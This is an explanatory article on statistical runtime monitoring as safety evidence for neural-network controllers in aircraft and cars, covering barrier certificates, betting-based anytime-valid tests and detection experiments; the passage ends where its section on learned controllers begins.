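# Statistical runtime monitoring as safety evidence for learned controllers in aircraft and cars

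## What is a learned controller, and what can a runtime monitor say about it?

A learned controller is a control program, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to data or train by trial and error instead of writing its rules by hand. Such programs steer drones, cars and experimental aircraft. They are the best option for jobs like reading a camera image, but a network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, and no single part of it corresponds to a requirement that an inspector could check. A runtime monitor is a separate, usually much simpler program that runs alongside the controller, tracks what the vehicle is doing, and raises an alarm when a stated condition appears to have failed. A statistical monitor combines evidence from many readings, because one odd reading proves little amid gusts and sensor noise. Engineers would like to use both alarms and long periods without them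 as evidence about safety, but the two differ greatly in how much evidence they provide.

### An aircraft on the centreline

Much of the research uses one example, an aircraft that taxis along a runway's centreline, steered by a neural network that reads a camera. Boeing developed an experimental system, TaxiNet, to do this. Its main requirement, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), was that the aircraft should always stay within 1.5 m of the line. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studied a version for a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan rolling at 5 m/s, with the camera on the right wing and the runway's edges 10 m to either side of the line. A network from that study is still used as a benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks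 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report of a contest between programs that prove facts about neural networks.

The aircraft runs in a control loop. The sensor, a camera, takes a picture, the controller turns it into a command, and the vehicle moves to a new position, where the camera takes the next picture. In the version that Katz and colleagues studied, the network uses each picture to estimate the cross-track error p, which is the distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. A linear formula then gives the steering angle, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. If the aircraft is 2 m off the centreline and pointing straight down the runway, it steers about 1.5 degrees back towards the centreline, which at that speed turns the nose by about 1.5 degrees each second.

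The steering rule is trivial, so correct steering depends on the network's estimates. If the network estimates an offset of zero when the aircraft is 2 m off course, the controller makes no correction. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives ordinary causes of estimation error: a finite set of training images, changing light and weather, and an imperfect camera. Because each command affects the next image, a small persistent error can carry the aircraft to places that the training images barely covered.

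### What a finite trace can settle

A trace is the recorded sequence of states that a system passes through in one run. For the taxiing aircraft, it is a list of pairs (p, θ), one per time step. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treated a property as a set of infinite sequences of states and classified properties by whether a finite part of a trace can violate them.

"The aircraft never leaves the runway" is a safety property. Any violation happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can undo it. "The aircraft eventually reaches the centreline" is what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property, because whatever has happened so far, the aircraft could still reach the centreline later. The long-run property that control engineers care about most is stability. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024)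 defines it as the distance to a set of goal states shrinking to zero as time goes to infinity.

A monitor has only the trace so far. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) analyses a logic with three possible answers: true whatever comes next, false whatever comes next, and undecided. For the aircraft, "never leaves the runway" becomes permanently false the moment p passes 10 m. Until then it is undecided, however long the run has lasted, because the aircraft could leave the runway in the next second. (Once the aircraft parks, that run was safe, but the next run is still undecided.) For stability, the answer stays undecided forever. Engineers can get round this by adding a deadline. "Within 1 m of the line after 16 seconds" can fail at an identifiable moment, so it is a safety property and a monitor can check it.

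### Certificates, and a car approaching a wall

Another approach is to use a certificate, a function of the system's state that proves a property for all time if it meets certain conditions everywhere in its domain. Each condition concerns only one state and the motion at that state, so a monitor can check the conditions on a finite trace even when the property concerns the infinite future. For stability, the usual certificate is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else and always decreasing along the system's motion.

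For safety it is a barrier certificate, or barrier function. Yu and colleagues give three conditions on such a function B for a system without randomness:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every state x where the system may start.
2. B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, the rate of change of B along the motion plus B itself is at least zero: dB/dt + B ≥ 0.

The third condition allows B to fall, but only at a rate no greater than its current value. If B starts at 9, it is therefore still at least 9e⁻ᵗ after t seconds, which is always positive. Since B is negative at every unsafe state, the system cannot reach any of them.

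Suppose a car starts at least 10 m from a wall and drives towards it. Let d be its distance from the wall in metres, and call any distance under 1 m unsafe. The function B = d − 1 clearly meets the first two conditions. If the car approaches at speed v, B falls at rate v, so the third condition becomes the speed limit v ≤ d − 1, which is 9 m/s when the wall is 10 m away and 2 m/s when it is 3 m away. A controller that always sets the speed to half of d − 1 obeys this limit everywhere. This proves, without any simulation, that the controller keeps the car safe.

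A monitor can check the third condition without knowing the car's equations of motion. Yu and colleagues take two successive readings, divide the change in B by the time between them, and use the result in place of the true rate. Suppose the readings are 5.0 m and, a tenth of a second later, 4.5 m. B has gone from 4 to 3.5, a rate of −5 per second. Because −5 + 4 is below zero, the monitor raises an alarm while the car is still 3.5 m from the unsafe zone.

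This does not mean the car will enter that zone. Suppose the brakes are weaker than the designers assumed and the real speed is 1.25 times d − 1. The third condition then fails at every distance, so the proof of safety is void. But the car is still safe, because it slows as it nears the wall and the remaining gap shrinks by a fixed proportion each second without ever closing.

Something similar happens with certificates that engineers learn from data. In a drone simulation by Yu and colleagues, a learned controller kept the drone out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time, while the barrier function learned alongside it met the third condition only 45.38% of the time. Training penalises violations at the states it happens to sample, and nothing forces the conditions to hold in between. (When the system itself is random, the third condition becomes one about averages, and checking it becomes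 a statistical problem.)

### Testing, proof and monitoring

Testing examines chosen runs, normally before deployment. Katz and colleagues simulated the taxiing aircraft from nine starting positions, and every run stayed on the runway and settled near the centre. They noted that this guarantees nothing about untested runs. For conventional software, testers can measure how much of the program their tests have run. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, points out that the common equivalent for a network, activating every neuron at least once, is easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

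A formal proof covers every behaviour of a model of the system. For the taxiing aircraft, that model must include what the camera would show, but no formula describes every picture of a runway. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a second network to generate 8-by-16-pixel images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two free variables that represent differences such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. They divided the possible states into 16,384 cells, bounded the possible steering commands in each, and worked out which cells could follow which. They proved that, in this model, the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, given a reasonably small heading error. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there.

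No amount of testing can give this kind of result, but it holds only for images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on images from a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) makes the general point that a guarantee carries over to the real system to the extent that the model of the sensor and scene is faithful. It describes the verification of camera-based controllers as still largely an open problem.

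Runtime monitoring examines a run as it happens, with the actual light, paint and tyres, and needs no model of the camera. But it covers only the states the vehicle visits, which is why *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) rates its guarantees below those of model checking, an exhaustive analysis of a formal model.

Monitoring also needs a condition that a program can evaluate. Goodloe contrasts an autopilot that must stay inside a geofence, which a monitor can check, with a classifier that must recognise a Persian cat, which a monitor cannot check. A monitor can check whether an aircraft stays on the runway, provided that it gets the aircraft's position from a source other than the network being monitored, since any error in the network's position estimate would also affect the check. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes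 a demonstration in which the position came from satellite navigation, inertial sensors and conventional image processing.

### Wrong alarms and missing ones

A false alarm is one that a monitor raises even though the monitored condition holds. Whether an alarm is false therefore depends on which condition is monitored. The alarm about the car with weak brakes was correct because the monitor was checking the certificate's third condition, which had failed. If it had been checking whether the car would come within 1 m of the wall, the same alarm would have been false.

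A missed detection is a violation for which the monitor raises no alarm, or raises one too late to act on. For example, an alarm raised only when the aircraft crosses the runway's edge is accurate but comes too late to prevent the violation.

Designers can often bound one of these errors and only measure the other. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) require that the chance of ever raising a false alarm, over a run of any length, stays below a level the user picks. They use experiments to assess how well their monitor detects real violations. The bound makes an alarm credible, but a monitor that never raises an alarm would also satisfy it, so the bound alone gives no reason to believe that the system is free of violations when no alarm is raised.

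### Certification and the assurance case

In safety certification, an authority decides whether a system meets the requirements for its intended use. In civil aviation, the authority typically works from an acceptable level of risk. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives an example of an acceptable level: one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations.

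An assurance case is a document that connects evidence to a target like that through a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim in Denney and Pai's taxiing case is that the risk of leaving the runway is acceptable. The next level has claims about causes, such as obscured centreline markings or a controller that steers away from the line for no reason, each with a probability. It also has claims that the safeguards work, including a runtime monitor, a means of disconnecting the perception network, and emergency braking. Test results, proofs and operating data form the bottom level. A monitor's record counts in certification only where it supports one of these claims, and which one depends on the monitor's job.

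### Guarding, counting and auditing

A monitor can act as a guard, whose alarm triggers a recovery function, a simpler and better-assured controller or action. Cofer's taxiing monitors could order the aircraft to slow or halt. To trigger them, the team took a poorly trained network that had seen only morning images and ran it in the afternoon. The monitor intervened before the aircraft broke its safety limits. The evidence from a guard is an argument about design: if the monitor reacts in time and the recovery function works, the system stays within its safety limits whatever the network does. The safety case then depends mostly on showing that those two parts work, and much less on the network's own reliability.

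A monitor can also be used to estimate a failure rate by counting failures and successes across runs. Denney and Pai work through invented but realistic figures for the safeguard that disconnects the perception network. It fails in 8 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 75%. In service, after operators relax its settings to move aircraft along faster, it fails 4 times in 10. Pooling the two records gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. The 4 failures also imply that the runway markings were obscured more often than planned, and with both revisions the estimated chance of a runway excursion rises from about 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. Counting smaller failures is useful because it allows this estimate to be updated without an actual excursion. The estimate has an uncertainty attached and is valid for conditions like those in which the counts were collected. If the monitor misses failures,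 the estimate makes the system look safer than it is.

The third job is to audit whether a certificate computed at design time still fits the deployed system. Giacobbe and colleagues start from the gap between simulation and reality, which can invalidate a certificate without any visible accident. On a wet evening, for example, the taxiing aircraft's network might make worse estimates than it did on simulator images, and the certificate's conditions might no longer hold even though the aircraft is still within 1.5 m of the line. An audit compares the change in the certificate's value between readings with the change that the certificate permits, and accumulates the discrepancies until they are too large to attribute to chance.

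An audit alarm is evidence against the proof. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states that an alarm does not directly predict entry into an unsafe state. They also used such alarms to trigger a predefined intervention, which makes the same monitor a guard, and unsafe runs became rarer. After an alarm, any claim in the assurance case that rested on the certificate is unsupported until someone repairs the certificate or finds other evidence. If the audit raises no alarm, it has not contradicted the certificate at the states the aircraft visited, and the strength of that result depends on the test's power to detect a violation there.

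## How does a monitor check a certificate while the system runs?

A certificate's conditions are easiest to check in a system without randomness, because two successive readings can then show that a condition has failed. Yu and colleagues designed two monitors for such systems. When wind, slippery ground or other chance events affect the system, checking the conditions becomes a statistical problem. Two papers from October 2026, one by Giacobbe and colleagues and one by Cao and colleagues, solve it using the mathematics of gambling.

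### Checking each reading

The simpler of the two monitors that Yu and colleagues built is the certificate policy monitor, or CertPM ("policy" is another word for controller). Given a barrier function B, it raises an alarm at a new state x in any of four cases:

1. x is an unsafe state.
2. x is a state where the system may start, and B(x) < 0.
3. B(x) < 0, whatever kind of state x is.
4. B(x) ≥ 0, but the estimated rate of change of B, plus B(x), is below zero.

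Case 3 is stricter than the definition of a barrier function, which allows B to be negative at some safe states. This does no harm, because a system that starts with B ≥ 0 never reaches a state with B < 0 if all the conditions hold. A negative value therefore means that a condition failed earlier, perhaps between two readings.

Case 4 uses the rate estimated from two successive readings, so its verdict always comes one reading late. The estimate is also an average over the interval, which can differ from the rate at its start. Yu and colleagues give a bound on the difference:

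error ≤ ½ · Δt · s · (g·k + s·h)

Here Δt is the time between readings, s is the system's greatest speed and g is the steepest slope of B. The constants k and h measure how sharply the velocity and the slope of B, respectively, change between states.

The car with weak brakes in the earlier example approaches the wall at 1.25(d − 1) m/s. When it is 5 m from the wall, B is 4 and is falling at 5 per second. A tenth of a second later, the car has slowed a little and is 4.53 m away, so the monitor computes a rate of −4.7. The error is 0.30, just inside the bound of 0.31. The verdict is still right, because −4.7 + 4 is below zero, as is the true value, −5 + 4.

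The error can make the monitor miss a milder fault. If the car drives at 1.02 times d − 1, the condition fails at every distance, but at 5 m the monitor computes −3.88 + 4 = 0.12 and raises no alarm. With a reading every hundredth of a second, it would compute −4.06 + 4 = −0.06 and raise one. Shorter intervals shrink this error in proportion, but they magnify sensor noise. When readings are a hundredth of a second apart, an error of 1 cm in the distance travelled becomes an error of 1 m/s in the computed speed.

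For stability, CertPM checks the conditions on a Lyapunov function instead. Case 1 then has no equivalent, since no finite trace can violate stability.

### Estimating the time left

The predictive policy monitor, PredPM, estimates how soon a failure could happen, whereas CertPM reports failures that have already happened. At each reading, PredPM computes separate times until the system could reach an unsafe state, reach a state with negative B, or violate the rate condition. It raises an alarm if any of these times is below its user-set threshold. The paper's formula reverses this inequality, which would produce warnings when danger is far off, but the text makes the intended meaning clear. With all thresholds at zero, PredPM is equivalent to CertPM.

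The monitor computes each time to failure by solving an optimisation problem. It starts from the current position and velocity, assumes that the acceleration can take any value up to a fixed maximum, and searches for the accelerations that would cause the failure soonest. The result is the least time in which any controller with that much acceleration could cause the failure, not a forecast of what the actual controller will do. The search is approximate, and if it misses the fastest route to failure, the computed time is too long and the warning comes late.

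Suppose the car is 5 m from the wall, moving at 3 m/s, and can accelerate by at most 4 m/s². At constant speed, it would come within 1 m of the wall in 1.33 seconds. At full acceleration, it would take 0.85 seconds, which is the time PredPM looks for. The car could break the certificate's speed limit, v ≤ d − 1, after only 0.14 seconds, because it is already moving at 3 m/s and the limit at 5 m is 4 m/s. If every threshold were half a second, the monitor would raise an alarm about the speed limit but not yet about the wall.

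### When the system itself is random

For random systems, Cao and colleagues use a barrier function with the opposite sign convention, so that a large B now means danger. It must meet these conditions:

1. B(x) ≥ 0 at every state x.
2. B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
3. At every safe state x, the expected value of B one step later is at most B(x).

If B meets all these conditions, a system that starts at x₀ stays safe forever with a probability of at least 1 − B(x₀). This follows from averaging B over all possible runs, with each run stopped if it becomes unsafe. By the third condition, the average never rises above B(x₀). B is at least 1 for every run that has become unsafe and at least 0 for the rest, so the share of unsafe runs is at most B(x₀).

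One of their test systems is a single number x that should stay between −1 and 1. At each step, the system draws a multiplier m uniformly from −1 to 2, and the next x is m·x(1 − x²). The certificate is B(x) = x². Since m² is 1 on average, the expected next value of B is x²(1 − x²)², which never exceeds x², so the third condition holds. From x = 0.4, B is 0.16, which guarantees at least an 84% chance of staying safe forever. The true chance is 100%, because x can never get past 0.77 in this system.

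But a single step from x = 0.4 has a 27% chance of increasing B, and can take it from 0.16 to 0.45. A monitor that raised an alarm at the first increase would reject this valid certificate within a few steps.

A random quantity is a supermartingale if its expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. Giacobbe and colleagues use the broader term supermartingale certificate for any function f of the state whose expected change per step must stay at or below some allowance. An allowance of zero gives the third barrier condition. A negative allowance forces f to fall on average, which can prove that the system will eventually reach a target. Such certificates can also have conditions on the value of f itself, like B(x) ≥ 1 at unsafe states. A monitor needs statistics only to check the expected change. It can check the conditions on value directly, with no risk of a false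 alarm, because it can detect a violation from a single state.

### From readings to scores

Giacobbe and colleagues explain their test with a robot that climbs over a hill. It starts at a distance of 10 from its target, and at each step it either moves 0.01 closer or slips back by 0.01. On flat ground it slips a quarter of the time, so it gets closer by 0.005 per step on average. The certificate f is the distance to the target, with an allowance of −0.005, which means the distance must shrink by at least 0.005 per step on average. Meeting this condition proves that the robot reaches the target with probability 1.

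The designers did not know about the hill, which lies between distances 7 and 3 and is steepest at 5. In the paper's worst case, the chance of slipping rises to 1/2 at the steepest point, where the robot makes no progress on average. The certificate's condition fails everywhere on the hill, but a slip looks the same there as on the flat.

At each step, the monitor computes a score by subtracting the allowance from the change in f and dividing the result by a loss bound. The loss bound is a positive number, chosen before the step, that is large enough to keep the score from falling below −1. For the robot, the loss bound is 0.02, so a slip scores (0.01 + 0.005)/0.02 = 0.75 and a forward step scores (−0.01 + 0.005)/0.02 = −0.25. The average score is zero when the robot slips a quarter of the time, and it is 0.25 at the steepest point. In general, the expected score is at most zero whenever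 the condition holds.

These numbers depend on some knowledge of the robot. Without it, the monitor could use the cruder limits that the allowance is at most zero and that the distance cannot shrink by more than its present value. The score would then be the change in distance divided by the distance. This would still control false alarms, but the crude allowance would make the average score zero at the steepest point, hiding the violation completely.

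In continuous time, the same method avoids CertPM's estimation error. If the condition holds at every instant, the expected change in f between two readings is at most the total allowance over that interval. The score can compare these two quantities without estimating a rate.

### Wealth, and when to raise the alarm

An ordinary significance test on the average score is unreliable here because it assumes that the number of readings is fixed in advance. A monitor checks the evidence after every reading and stops at the first striking result, which chance alone will eventually produce. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this practice back to the 1940s. The statistician Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954.

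Their alternative is to treat the test as a game of chance. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the certificate, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the certificate holds. If the gambler gets rich anyway, the certificate is probably wrong. Both of the October 2026 monitors do this in software, in a loop:

1. Choose a stake λ, using only the readings so far.
2. Take the next reading and compute its score.
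3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λ × score.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth has reached 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm probability that the user accepts. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20.

With a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the robot monitor's wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slipped twice, stepped forward and slipped again, the monitor's wealth would go from 1 to 1.38, 1.89, 1.65 and then 2.27. Going from 1 to 20 would take ten slips in a row.

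On flat ground the average factor is ¼ × 1.375 + ¾ × 0.875, which is exactly 1. The typical outcome is worse than that average suggests. In most long runs the wealth shrinks by about 2% per step, and a few lucky runs with much greater wealth keep the average at 1. At a slip chance of 1/2, the wealth typically grows by nearly 10% per step and reaches 20 in about 32 steps. (The robot cannot get far in 32 steps, so if it begins at the steepest point, its slip chance stays above 0.45 throughout.)

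The threshold of 1/δ comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. While the certificate holds, the expected score is at most zero, so the expected wealth after the next step is at most the present wealth, whatever the stake. The wealth is therefore a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative, and the argument that limited the chance of B reaching 1 applies again. If the gambler stops playing once the wealth reaches 20, and a share p of all runs get that far, those runs contribute at least 20p to the average wealth. That average cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 1/20. In general, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however long the run.

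Because Ville's inequality covers the whole path, the operator may look at the wealth after every reading, stop at any time for any reason, or extend a run that was due to end. An alarm remains valid even if the wealth later falls. However, *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) points out that the inequality justifies continuing the same test, but not changing the test or the experiment partway through. Cao and colleagues keep the controller and the barrier function fixed during a run and make any updates between runs.

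The guarantee also covers a certificate that holds at first and fails later. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that the chance of an alarm before the first violation is at most δ. For the robot, the chance of an alarm on the flat approach to the hill is at most 5%. If a certificate has several conditions on expected change, the user can run one monitor for each and divide δ among them. This works even though all the monitors use the same readings.

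Dividing δ also helps limit false alarms across repeated runs. Cao and colleagues reset the wealth to 1 at the start of each run, so the false-alarm limit applies to each run separately. At 5%, a fleet with a valid certificate could expect up to five false alarms in 100 runs. To keep the chance of any false alarm in those 100 runs at 5%, the operator can divide δ by 100, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000. Detection time grows by a much smaller factor because wealth grows exponentially during a steady violation. At a slip chance of 1/2, the robot's monitor would typically need 82 steps instead of 32.

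### How large a stake?

The false-alarm guarantee holds for any stakes, as long as the monitor sets each one before it reads the score and the wealth cannot go negative. The stakes affect only how quickly the monitor detects a real violation, but the effect is large. The table gives the typical number of steps the robot monitor's wealth takes to grow from 1 to 20 at two slip chances, both of which violate the certificate.

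| Stake | Slip chance 0.3 | Slip chance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | about 470 | about 52 |
| 0.5 | about 1,450 | about 32 |
| 1 | never, because wealth shrinks | about 22 |

A stake that is too large loses money even when the gambler is right. The usual remedy is to maximise the expected logarithm of the wealth, an idea Ramdas and colleagues credit to a 1956 paper by Kelly. Logarithms turn the repeated multiplication into a sum, so the stake with the highest average logarithm gives the fastest growth in the long run. For a slip chance of 0.3, the best stake is 0.27. For a slip chance of 0.5, it would be 1.33, which would multiply the wealth by 2 after a slip and by 0.67 after a forward step. These factors are the ratios of each outcome's probability under the violation to its probability under the certificate, and no other bet grows faster. The method of Giacobbe and colleagues limits stakes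 to 1 because scores can be as low as −1, but this makes little difference for the robot, raising the number of steps from 21 to 22.

In practice nobody knows the slip chance on the hill beforehand, so the monitor has to learn the stake as it goes. Both monitors build on a method from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, who set each bet from past observations. Giacobbe and colleagues try two rules:

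- The log-return rule picks the stake that would have made the most of past scores, up to a cap below 1.
- The moment rule divides the sum of past scores by twice the sum of their squares, with a cap of 0.5. It needs less computation and never bets more than the log-return rule does on the same history.

After 40 slips in 100 steps, the stake would be 0.8 under the log-return rule and 0.29 under the moment rule. If past scores add up to zero or less, the stake is zero under both rules and the wealth does not change.

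The robot needs about 600 steps to reach the hill. If the monitor could not sit out bets and always staked 0.5, its wealth would typically have fallen to about 4 millionths by then, and it would need about 165 steps at a slip chance of 1/2 to raise an alarm.

Even when the monitor can sit out, 600 scores from flat ground reveal little about the hill and can hide the first signs of trouble. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore let the rules give more weight to recent scores, or to scores from nearby states. Weighting by state suits a vehicle that keeps returning to the same bad stretch. Since the right weighting depends on the fault, their monitor splits its money among several accounts with different weightings and adds up their balances. The total remains a supermartingale while the certificate holds, so the false-alarm guarantee still applies. If the money is split equally among five accounts,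 one account must grow by a further factor of five to raise the alarm on its own, which takes about 17 more steps at the growth rate of the robot example. The monitor also keeps some money in reserve and opens new accounts at intervals, so some of its money is always untouched by earlier losses.

Cao and colleagues bet directly on the change in B from one reading to the next. Their stake is the sum of recent changes divided by the sum of their squares, or zero if the sum of changes is negative. The weight of each change falls by 8% per step, so a change from twelve steps ago has just over a third of the weight of a new one. Without this weighting, the sum of changes would equal the current B minus the initial B, and a long early decline could hide a sharp rise later.

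They also cap the stake at 1/B(x), which keeps the wealth from falling below zero because B cannot fall below zero. But a stake at the cap would still lose everything if B dropped to zero in one step. Ramdas and colleagues call such a bet "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it, because wealth stays at zero once it gets there, and the monitor can never respond to later evidence.

A simpler monitor would always stake the full 1/B(x). Its wealth is then the current B divided by the starting B, so it raises an alarm when B has grown twentyfold. This is statistically valid, but it depends heavily on the starting point. In the example with B = x², a run from x = 0.1 would trigger the alarm at about x = 0.45. A run from x = 0.4 would need B to reach 3.2, but B is below 1 at every safe state, so no alarm could come before the system was unsafe.

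### Moving the threshold during a run

Many runs have a known maximum length, such as a flight with limited fuel. Cao and colleagues use this to make the alarm threshold change over time. If a run lasts at most K steps, their monitor raises an alarm at step t when the wealth reaches

a^(K − t) / δ

The user picks the number a, which they call the patience parameter. If a = 1, the threshold is 1/δ throughout.

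If a is above 1, the threshold starts high and falls to 1/δ by the end of the run. In their default setting, with 400 steps and δ = 5%, it falls from about 1,090 to 20. The chance of a false alarm over the whole run is still at most 5%, and the chance of one in the first half is at most 0.7%. They suggest this for a drone that wobbles briefly after take-off. Detection is slower because this threshold is never below the constant one, so it can delay or prevent an alarm but never trigger one earlier.

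If a is below 1, the threshold starts low and rises to 1/δ. This favours early alarms, which might suit a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, but it weakens the guarantee. In one such setting, the threshold starts at about 7, and the limit on the probability of a false alarm during the run rises from 5% to 13.6%. Cao and colleagues also prove that if a threshold fixed in advance falls below 1/δ at any step, some valid betting process has a false-alarm probability above δ. The choice of a therefore depends on whether a needless stop or a late one would do more damage.

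### How long detection takes

Ville's inequality says nothing about how quickly a monitor detects a violation, or whether it does so at all. For that, Giacobbe and colleagues prove a separate result. If a violation persists for N readings, the monitor raises an alarm by the end of them with a probability of at least 1 − γ, provided that

N ≥ (8/ε²) · ln(1/(δργ))

Here ε is the smallest expected score during the violation, so it measures how severe the violation is, and ρ is the betting account's capital when the violation begins. The result needs several assumptions:

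- The expected score, given everything so far, is at least ε at every one of the N readings.
- No score is above 1. (The false-alarm guarantee needs only the lower limit of −1.)
- The account uses a constant stake of ε/2 throughout.

Because of the last assumption, the result does not directly cover the adaptive rules, and the user has to guess ε to set the stake.

With δ = γ = 0.05 and ρ = 1 (a 5% limit on false alarms, a 95% chance of detection and no earlier losses), the formula gives about 4,800 readings for ε = 0.1 and about 479,000 for ε = 0.01. At ten readings per second, collecting them takes 8 minutes for ε = 0.1 and more than 13 hours for ε = 0.01, which is far longer than an aircraft spends taxiing.

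These figures are conservative. For the robot at a slip chance of 1/2, ε is 0.25 and the formula gives 767 steps, whereas a stake of 0.5 typically needs 32. Part of the gap comes from the smaller stake of 0.125, which would typically need about 104 steps. The rest arises because the formula must hold for scores that swing the full range from −1 to 1, and because it is based on detection in 95% of cases instead of about half.

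The account's earlier losses affect the number of readings needed less than severity does, since ρ appears only inside the logarithm. The monitor needs roughly twice as many readings if the account has shrunk to a thousandth of its starting capital, but a hundred times as many if the violation is a tenth as severe. ε depends on the monitor's design as well as on the fault, because every score is a fraction of the loss bound. If the robot's designers had set that bound at 0.2 per step instead of 0.02, every score would be a tenth as large, and the formula would give 76,700 steps for the same hill.

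## How often do these monitors catch a broken certificate?

In published experiments, all on simulated systems, the monitors caught anywhere from none to all of the faulty runs. The detection rate depends mostly on how badly the fault breaks the certificate's condition, how much of the run the system spends in states where the condition fails, and how soon the run ends or becomes dangerous.

### False alarms under certificates known to be valid

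To measure false alarms, experimenters need a certificate that they know is valid. Cao and colleagues proved that their certificates were valid for two small systems, then simulated 1,000 runs of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, with a false-alarm limit of 5%.

One of the systems was the earlier example with B = x². With a constant threshold, at most 0.9% of the runs from any one starting state had false alarms. A threshold that favours early alarms raised this maximum to 3.5%, against a theoretical limit of 13.6%. The other system, a two-variable oscillator, produced no false alarms in a million runs. The simpler monitor that always stakes the full 1/B(x) reached 4.8% at its worst starting state, so real runs can come close to the limit. Since the limit is a theorem, these results mainly confirm that the software implements it correctly, and the evidence on detection has to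 come from experiments.

### Severity and exposure

Giacobbe and colleagues ran three suites of tests, with 50 runs per setting and a false-alarm limit of 5%. Their control suite contains a heated building, a pair of water tanks, and a moving point that a standard linear controller steers back to a target. These systems are simple enough that the researchers could compute the certificate's expected change exactly, so they knew which readings came from a violation. Each fault was present from the start of a run, and a run could last up to 32,768 readings.

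The study compared three ways of using past scores to set the stake: weighting them all equally, favouring recent ones, and favouring scores from nearby states. The table shows how many of the 50 runs raised an alarm. Where at least half did, it also gives the median delay, measured in readings. Severity is the average expected score during violations, and exposure is the share of readings that violate the condition.

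| Fault | Severity | Exposure | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 0.015 | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 0.031 | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, 35% chance of extra inflow per step | 0.0056 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, 45% chance of extra inflow per step | 0.0062 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller 5% weaker | 0.0096 | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
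| Linear controller 20% weaker | 0.038 | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building, the condition fails at some temperatures but holds on average over the whole run, so a monitor that weights all scores equally has little basis for betting. When the monitor gave more weight to scores from similar temperatures, it caught the fault in every run. Detection was about four times faster with a heating loss of 12% than with a loss of 8%. The larger loss doubled the severity and raised the exposure by half.

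The tank runs come close to isolating the effect of exposure, because more frequent inflow doubled the exposure but barely changed the severity. The number of runs with an alarm rose from 0 to 34. Even then, the median delay was 28,507 readings, or 48 minutes at ten readings per second.

The linear controller's condition fails at every reading, so its faults differ only in severity. The 5% fault is a quarter as severe as the 20% fault, so by the detection formula given earlier, it should take about 16 times as many readings to detect. For the monitor with equal weights, that would be about 36,000 readings, more than the whole run contains. It is therefore unsurprising that this monitor caught the 5% fault in fewer than half of the runs.

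These rates are approximate because each setting had only 50 runs. A monitor with a true detection rate of 95% would catch the broken certificate in all 50 runs about 8% of the time.

### Faults that come and go

For their synthetic suite, Giacobbe and colleagues built violations into artificial processes, including the robot on the hill, so that they could control the timing. The next table gives the median delays, measured in readings, for four of the six kinds of process. The two weighted methods gave equal weight to each of five ranges of time or distance.

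| Violation | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present throughout | 2,126 | 2,183 | 3,351 |
| Starts late and continues | 3,204 | 668 | 2,141 |
| Starts late and then stops | under half caught | 914 | under half caught |
| Recurs at one place | under half caught | 1,102 | 571 |

Favouring recent scores worked best for the faults that started late, and favouring nearby states worked best for the fault that recurred. Each run with the recurring fault visited the faulty region eight times, for 64 readings each time, with up to about 4,000 healthy readings between visits. The monitor could combine the evidence from all the visits.

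No weighting was best for every fault. When the violation was present throughout, monitors that favoured nearby states took over 50% longer to detect it than monitors with equal weighting. Very short faults are hard to detect with any of the weightings. In an example run with a violation lasting 256 readings, none of six monitors raised an alarm.

The monitor that gives more weight to nearby states raised an alarm in an average of 79.6% of synthetic runs and 83.8% of control runs across the faulty settings. The averages were 62.2% and 29.7%, respectively, with equal weighting, and 77.0% and 28.2% with more weight on recent scores. These averages depend on which faults the experimenters chose. A suite with more faults like the 5% controller loss would have lower averages, so 83.8% is not an estimate of how often the monitor would catch a fault in service.

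### Learned controllers and certificates

The third suite is the most relevant to learned control. It contains 16 pairs of neural-network controllers and certificates from earlier research, for tasks such as avoiding collisions and balancing a pendulum. The injected faults were slips, sensor offsets, gusts and a constant push from an actuator.

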